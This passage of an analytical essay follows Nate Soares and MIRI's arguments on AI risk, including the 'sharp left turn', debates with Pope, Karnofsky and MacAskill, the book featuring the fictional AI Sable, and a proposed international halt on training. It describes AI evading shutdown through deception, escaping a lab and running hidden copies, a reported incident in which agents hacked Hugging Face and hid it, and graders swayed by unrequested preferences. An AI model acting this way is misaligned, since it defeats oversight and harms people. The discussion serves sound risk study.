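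MIRI does not appear to have released the private research since. In 2018 Soares also mentioned solving the original version of one problem from the older agenda, about how an AI can trust its successors, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but it does not seem to have appeared. Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, was still giving top priority to results of this kind when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He accepted that some research should be secret, but said that his time at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on secret research and that he found it hard to see how it could do the world much good.

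In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a donor asked MIRI for at least the cost and general type of the projects it considered too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not why the institute publishes no full list of outputs and budgets, and that MIRI prefers donors who will pay for varied experiments without a detailed justification of each. The employee's personal opinion was that "the research push of 2020/2021" was the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. Those dates only partly match the programme that began in 2017, so the remark may concern a later effort.

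MIRI (2025) says technical research was its main focus until about 2022. In the 2020 update, after the failure of MIRI's private research, its leaders were still pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from other researchers, and Soares spent part of 2022 explaining why.

### The sharp left turn

The explanation centres on what Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), called a "sharp left turn". He predicted that an AI's abilities will at some point extend to new situations while its alignment does not. His argument has four main steps:

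1. Some team will build an AI that copes so well with unfamiliar situations that it can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training in its most impressive feats.
2. Its abilities will hold up in those situations because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
3. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what its makers want, since good thinking can serve almost any goal.
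4. As it becomes more capable, it will have reasons to get round the training that made it accept shutdown or limit its effects, as in the shutdown problem.

Soares imagined a company whose AIs behave well in video games and simulations. They follow goals given in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one of the AIs becomes much more capable. It keeps the habits that help it think but starts trying to avoid shutdown, by deception if necessary. Its earlier good behaviour did not predict this, because its abilities and its training had never conflicted so strongly.

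Soares's evidence for this is human evolution, a comparison that the agent foundations agenda had made only in passing. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and gave them hunger and sexual desire because these led to offspring. Their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction but did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying food for its own sake. Their abilities also grew enormously, and with machines they now travel faster and higher, and carry more weight, than any other animal. They did this without being able to redesign their own brains, so the argument does not require an AI that rewrites itself.

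Soares said he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard parts of alignment. He did not think the technical problem was extraordinarily difficult, and compared it to mastering an ordinary scientific field. In a follow-up post, he went through other researchers' proposals to show why he considered the sharp left turn neglected.

He also answered the charge that his prediction could never be proved wrong. Good scores on moral questions would not reassure him, because he expected models to get better at those before the turn. He would change his mind if a scientific understanding of intelligence undermined the idea, or if AIs passed certain levels of ability without the turn happening, but he could not specify the levels. By 2026 AI agents could carry out alignment experiments for two days at a time, and nobody had reported a sudden collapse of alignment as they reached that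 point. This is evidence against him, but it is weak because he never defined the level of ability at which he expected the turn.

### The dispute over evolution

The researcher Quintin Pope criticized the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so a species improves mainly through small genetic changes, one generation at a time. Humans escaped this limit by passing on what they learned through culture. Pope estimated that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. At that rate, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survived them.

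On this account, human abilities rose sharply because evolution had previously discarded nearly everything that brains learned. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns, so they cannot get a similar jump by ending such waste. Pope compared evolution to a car maker that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing from this about the safety of their own.

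Pope also rejected Soares's comparison between people using condoms and a misaligned AI, which treats modern humans like a model trained in one setting and used in another. Pope argued that because every human brain starts learning afresh in the world it is born into, a modern person is more like a new model trained on different data than an old one behaving unexpectedly.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from historical comparison, because no two cases have quite the same causes. A defender of the landmine example answered in the discussion that two cases can look alike but have such different causes that one teaches us nothing about the other.

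Pope's objection most weakens the first step of Soares's argument, the sudden leap in ability. Even there, Pope oversimplifies the history. Chimpanzees and whales also pass on learned behaviour but have not made a leap like the human one, so something about human brains must have mattered too. Soares can still claim, without appealing to evolution, that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. But the claim then rests mainly on his picture of how minds work, which is much weaker support than a historical example.

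Pope thought AI progress might still become very fast, either because AIs help with AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expected most alignment methods to survive such jumps, but thought self-gathered data was riskier because it could draw an AI away from human values. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, Steven Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides, partly by considering how closely people supervise the AI and how much it learns on its own. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

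### Could an AI safely do alignment research?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, questioned Soares about a related claim in late 2022. Soares held that training an AI to do research good enough to advance alignment would almost certainly make it dangerous, unless someone found a new way to prevent this. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) summarises their exchange, and Soares reviewed it in full.

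They tested the claim on a deliberately mild form of training. A model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would learn to predict text until it had the raw ability to do a top alignment researcher's work. About ten rounds of further training would then push it towards imitating one such researcher, Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

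Soares thought that the imitation would become capable of original research before it was safe. To predict what Alice does at the edge of human knowledge, the model must pick up general habits such as reconsidering what she is trying to achieve, keeping her options open and removing obstacles. Without these habits it would be harmless but useless for original research. Human writing is full of them, and a model that gets them slightly wrong can detect that it is making no progress. Alice's decency is harder to learn. She does not murder strangers for research money, but neither would a sensible person in her position who secretly wanted to conquer the world, so her ordinary behaviour does little to distinguish her from such a person. Nothing corrects a slightly wrong version of decency once the model is working on problems unlike those in its training.

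Karnofsky found this plausible but much less likely than Soares did. He thought an AI might do excellent alignment research while remaining "dumb in many ways", without the kind of reflection that changes its goals. He also thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach it to avoid blatantly terrible actions. But he agreed that if even this mild method had less than about a 10% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, the world could not count on luck.

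When Karnofsky asked Soares where his confidence came from, Soares described a game he had played in his head. He would propose a way for the AI to go wrong, an imagined opponent would name a training example that should have prevented it, and they would continue until one of them had to say something far-fetched. Soares expected to win, but admitted that the moves were invented, that real players would struggle to agree on the winner, and that his answer was probably frustrating. Karnofsky wrote that he did not trust Soares to have thought the matter through as well as Soares believed he had, and he was right to be cautious because nobody else could check the imagined game.

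Karnofsky and Soares discussed what evidence could change their minds. Karnofsky said Soares should change his mind somewhat if AIs trained in roughly the existing way became the main contributors to truly original alignment papers while still reasoning badly in other respects. Soares doubted they would agree on which papers counted. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 come close to meeting this standard, and their results support Karnofsky's view. But they were improving scores that people had already defined, and Soares's argument concerns research in which nobody can say what the next step should be.

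### His estimates at the time

In 2021, commenting on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 77% or more. In his 2022 post he wrote of "a very large chance of AGI killing us", and rejected the argument that people should work on the problem even if the risk is tiny. He also said he would happily call an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and thought it silly to demand a mathematical proof of safety.

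Karnofsky believed Soares was about 85% confident in his claim about AI research. Soares added that his "nines on doom", an overall probability of disaster above 90%, came from his belief that there are many separate ways to fail, not from being that sure of any one claim. If one danger has an 85% chance of causing disaster and another has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one does so is 92.5% if the two are unrelated. But if alignment turns out to be easier than Soares thinks, several dangers may become less likely together, and adding more of them to the list then raises the total much less.

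## The case that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the call for a halt

By the end of 2023, MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. In a strategy update at the start of 2024, Bourgon listed three objectives: to raise the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a wide public, and to keep funding some research. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to succeed.

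OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been better than some at MIRI expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further breakthroughs. The other reason was the public's unexpected interest in the warnings. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

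Soares thinks it would be a tragedy for humanity to give up superintelligence forever, but he and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather see researchers make humans smarter first, for instance by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. The length of the halt would then depend on a technology that barely exists. One MIRI colleague dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that technical research was what the institute did best and would sway officials more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

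In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander, who was making grants for AI safety work, asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of its better-connected rivals. According to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), MIRI answered "moral clarity". Most people in the field, Alexander included, were looking for modest measures that might help a little, but MIRI thought these were as inadequate as a hard hat against an asteroid.

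### The book and its argument

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and it made two of the *New York Times* nonfiction best-seller lists, one for hardcovers alone and one that also counts e-books. Reviewers disagreed sharply. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari wrote that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments, while in *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker called Soares and Yudkowsky earnest but wrong, and said they had failed to make a scientific case from evidence.

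Their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies grow AI by training it, and nobody understands the result well enough to give it chosen goals.
2. Training an AI to be competent gives it goals as a side effect, and these will differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have reason to take the resources people need and to remove anyone who might switch it off, and it would win.
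4. Failure at that point kills everyone, so there is no second try.
5. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and governments should stop everyone from trying.

The middle third of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from its lab, runs copies of itself on machines nobody is watching and eventually releases a virus. Soares and Yudkowsky offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast. To show that their conclusion does not depend on an intelligence explosion, they gave Sable little ability to improve itself, and it becomes vastly superhuman only after humanity has lost control. Soares said in October 2026 that he would expect a real escape to go faster.

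### Does training produce the wrong goals?

Few people dispute that developers understand their models poorly, since a large one contains hundreds of billions of numbers or more. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for the magazine *Asterisk*, questioned what follows from this. Yudkowsky had already concluded that AI would end up with alien values in 2006, when he still expected programmers to write it by hand. If he expects the same outcome either way, the main reason for it cannot be that today's AI is grown rather than programmed. Collier added that training on human writing might make AI less alien. It is easy to understand, for example, why some chatbots flatter their users, since flattery keeps people engaged and makes the products more profitable.

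Collier's point does not refute the conclusion, because a danger can have more than one cause. But it does show that opacity alone proves little, since people learn whom to trust without being able to inspect one another's neurons.

The book therefore relies more on its second premise, which it supports partly with the comparison to human evolution. Rob Bensinger of MIRI restated the argument for that premise without evolution in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that because training rewards success, it tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that together happen to produce success in training. When a model misbehaves, its developers fix that behavior but leave the drives in place. Bensinger gave the example of safeguards that fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

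Bensinger was answering the philosopher William MacAskill, who had posted a review of the book on X. MacAskill argued that AI developers have tools natural selection lacked, such as testing a model in many different situations, and that today's models are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. Bensinger agreed about the tools and that alignment need not be perfect. But he worried that a more capable AI keeps discovering new options, so its goals must lead to good results in situations nobody anticipated.

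Collier thought the book left out successes that didn't suit its argument. It cites Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that raged at a reporter in 2023, without mentioning that open hostility like this had become extremely rare among chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people. She accepted that the methods that made it rare might not work on much more capable systems.

More recent evidence is mixed. The success of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers suggests that training can reduce known faults. But Gioino reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide the attack. This is strong evidence against any claim that training already makes agents trustworthy. It is weaker evidence about the agents' lasting goals, because an agent may break rules just to finish a job.

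Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the book never establishes that a capable AI must want anything, then reported an Anthropic experiment that cuts against this objection. Models grading transcripts judged positively about 74% of the time when told that a negative judgment would get the author punished, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive judgment would. The models seem to have acted on a preference that the grading task did not call for, as Soares would predict. But wanting to spare someone from punishment is a very human preference, which favours Collier.

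### Would it win, and is there only one try?

According to the book, an AI with strange purposes would be no more likely to fill the future with flourishing people than humans are to build houses with a prime number of stones. Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject several ways people might survive anyway, such as being useful to the AI, trading with it or becoming its pets. Collier found some of their answers good and others less convincing, and complained that all the answers dated from 2008 or earlier.

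MacAskill suggested that a misaligned superintelligence might still be safe if it disliked risk, since trying to seize power is risky. Bensinger replied that leaving humans in charge is also risky for the AI, because they might build a rival. The AI's position would determine which risk is larger, and a weak AI would have good reason to wait.

Soares compares fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. He is sure Carlsen would win but not which piece would deliver checkmate. This is a good answer to critics who demand the exact steps of a takeover. But it assumes an even start, and a strong chess player can still lose after giving up enough pieces. When an AI first escaped, people would control the power stations and chip factories. The comparison works only if the AI's advantage in intelligence is large enough to make up for that, though companies improve its starting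 position by connecting their strongest models to the internet.

The "no second try" premise drew the most criticism from people who already worry about AI. Collier argued that the premise depends on a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, which the book covers in two sentences. If progress is continuous, she wrote, people will have more than one chance. She also noted that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost immediately from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but that it has spent years between the two.

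Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that slow progress gives people practice on easier problems but leaves only one attempt at the hard one. He compared this to finding an asteroid late, when all past experience with spacecraft is relevant but there is still only one chance to deflect it. Bensinger compared slow progress to a ruler giving a general one new soldier a day. This doesn't make a coup impossible, and the general's loyalty while the army is small is little evidence of what he will do once he could succeed.

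The general is a troubling example because his behaviour need not change until it is too late. But the example starts with someone who may already want power, and the second premise was supposed to settle whether training produces such an AI. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed more directly in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He argued that the path to superintelligence offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. MacAskill listed some in his response to Bensinger: help from AIs near human level, extra time gained by controlling them, and even deals with misaligned ones. Bensinger had said that today's alignment work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all of this together would be insufficient too.

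The book does not answer that well enough to justify its title. Its premises are all plausible, but a reader who gives each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about a 41% chance that all four are true. Alexander put MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99%, and gave a range of 5 to 30% for more moderate people in the field. MacAskill's range is 1 to 10%. Shlegeris would have endorsed a book making the weaker argument that survival is unclear and that developers are not on course to justify confidence in their safety.

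Bensinger thought such differences mattered far less than whether governments should be able to stop the race. He had first accused MacAskill of more or less telling governments to sit back, which MacAskill denied. MacAskill favours having more options, including monitoring computing power, and wants to slow any intelligence explosion. But he rejects the idea that only a global moratorium makes a real difference.

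### What the halt would forbid

The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Harms pointed out that eight of them cost over $200,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team worked out a fuller version as a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses:

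- Below 10²² operations, training needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor it.
- Above 10²⁴, training is prohibited. Further training of an existing model is prohibited above 10²³.

These limits are far below what leading companies use. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could allow specialised training for purposes such as medicine.

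Enforcement depends mainly on controlling chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory. They would look for existing chips through company reports, intelligence work, whistleblowers and unusual power consumption. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, would have to move to a monitored facility, where inspectors could check whether it was running an existing model or training a new one.

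An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and might achieve half of that in practice. By a rough calculation, sixteen of them would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, so a small lab could break the monitoring rule without anyone noticing. The same sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴.

Better training methods would shorten that time or make a smaller model more dangerous. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, faster AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. These restrictions are much harder to verify than limits on chip clusters, which need buildings and power supplies, because two researchers can discuss an algorithm anywhere. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

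Members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, they could carry out targeted cyberattacks or military strikes, even against countries that never signed. They would have to publicly explain their reasons, limit collateral harm and stop once the project stopped. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

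### Could it work, and who would control it?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. MIRI replies that political will often seems missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion produces it. It proposes starting with easy steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and then moving to advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of inspection methods.

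MacAskill thought a halt was extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. Stopping the leaders would let others catch up, so more competitors would be ready to race if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also worried about the campaign itself, because he had once tried to interest a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI and that this was dumb.

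Collier reported that mainstream safety organisations see the limits the book proposes as impossible to implement and ruinous for the global economy. Harms saw no mechanism for economic ruin, since existing AI would keep working and people would only miss future gains. He is right that slower growth is not a collapse, but Scher and colleagues themselves expect costs to industry and financial markets. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warned about the costs of a shutdown and found the book overconfident. He still called the book "a much-needed missing piece" because he thought the field had too little paranoia.

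The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. At first the United States and China would be the only members of the council that governs the treaty, and it would act only unanimously. Neither could loosen the rules alone, but together they could decide which research the rest of the world may do and review whether a strike on another country was justified. A country could leave with a year's notice, during which the coalition could remove its means of building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course carries more. That is plausible if superintelligence is close and would give its owner enormous power, but much less so if AI progress stalls, because the inspectors and research bans would remain.

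### Soares's campaign and the state of the law

Soares has not softened his demands. In his October 2026 interview with Nicholas Thompson, he put the chance that humanity does not have another decade above 50%. That estimate differs from the claim in the book's title because it also depends on how soon somebody builds superintelligence and whether governments intervene first. He called rogue superintelligence more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which cannot escape or make themselves more explosive. He could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if the centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. With an unlimited budget, he said, he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips. He took some hope from the Hugging Face attack because it had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knew, causing lasting harm.

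American politicians have moved towards Soares's position, though not as far as a halt. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected neither to advance. By 4 December there were three more detailed proposals, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

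The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer, comes closest to what Soares wants. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a project almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, and Hashim and colleagues call that delay the bill's biggest problem. Like the other two bills, it is domestic and would leave foreign developers free to continue.
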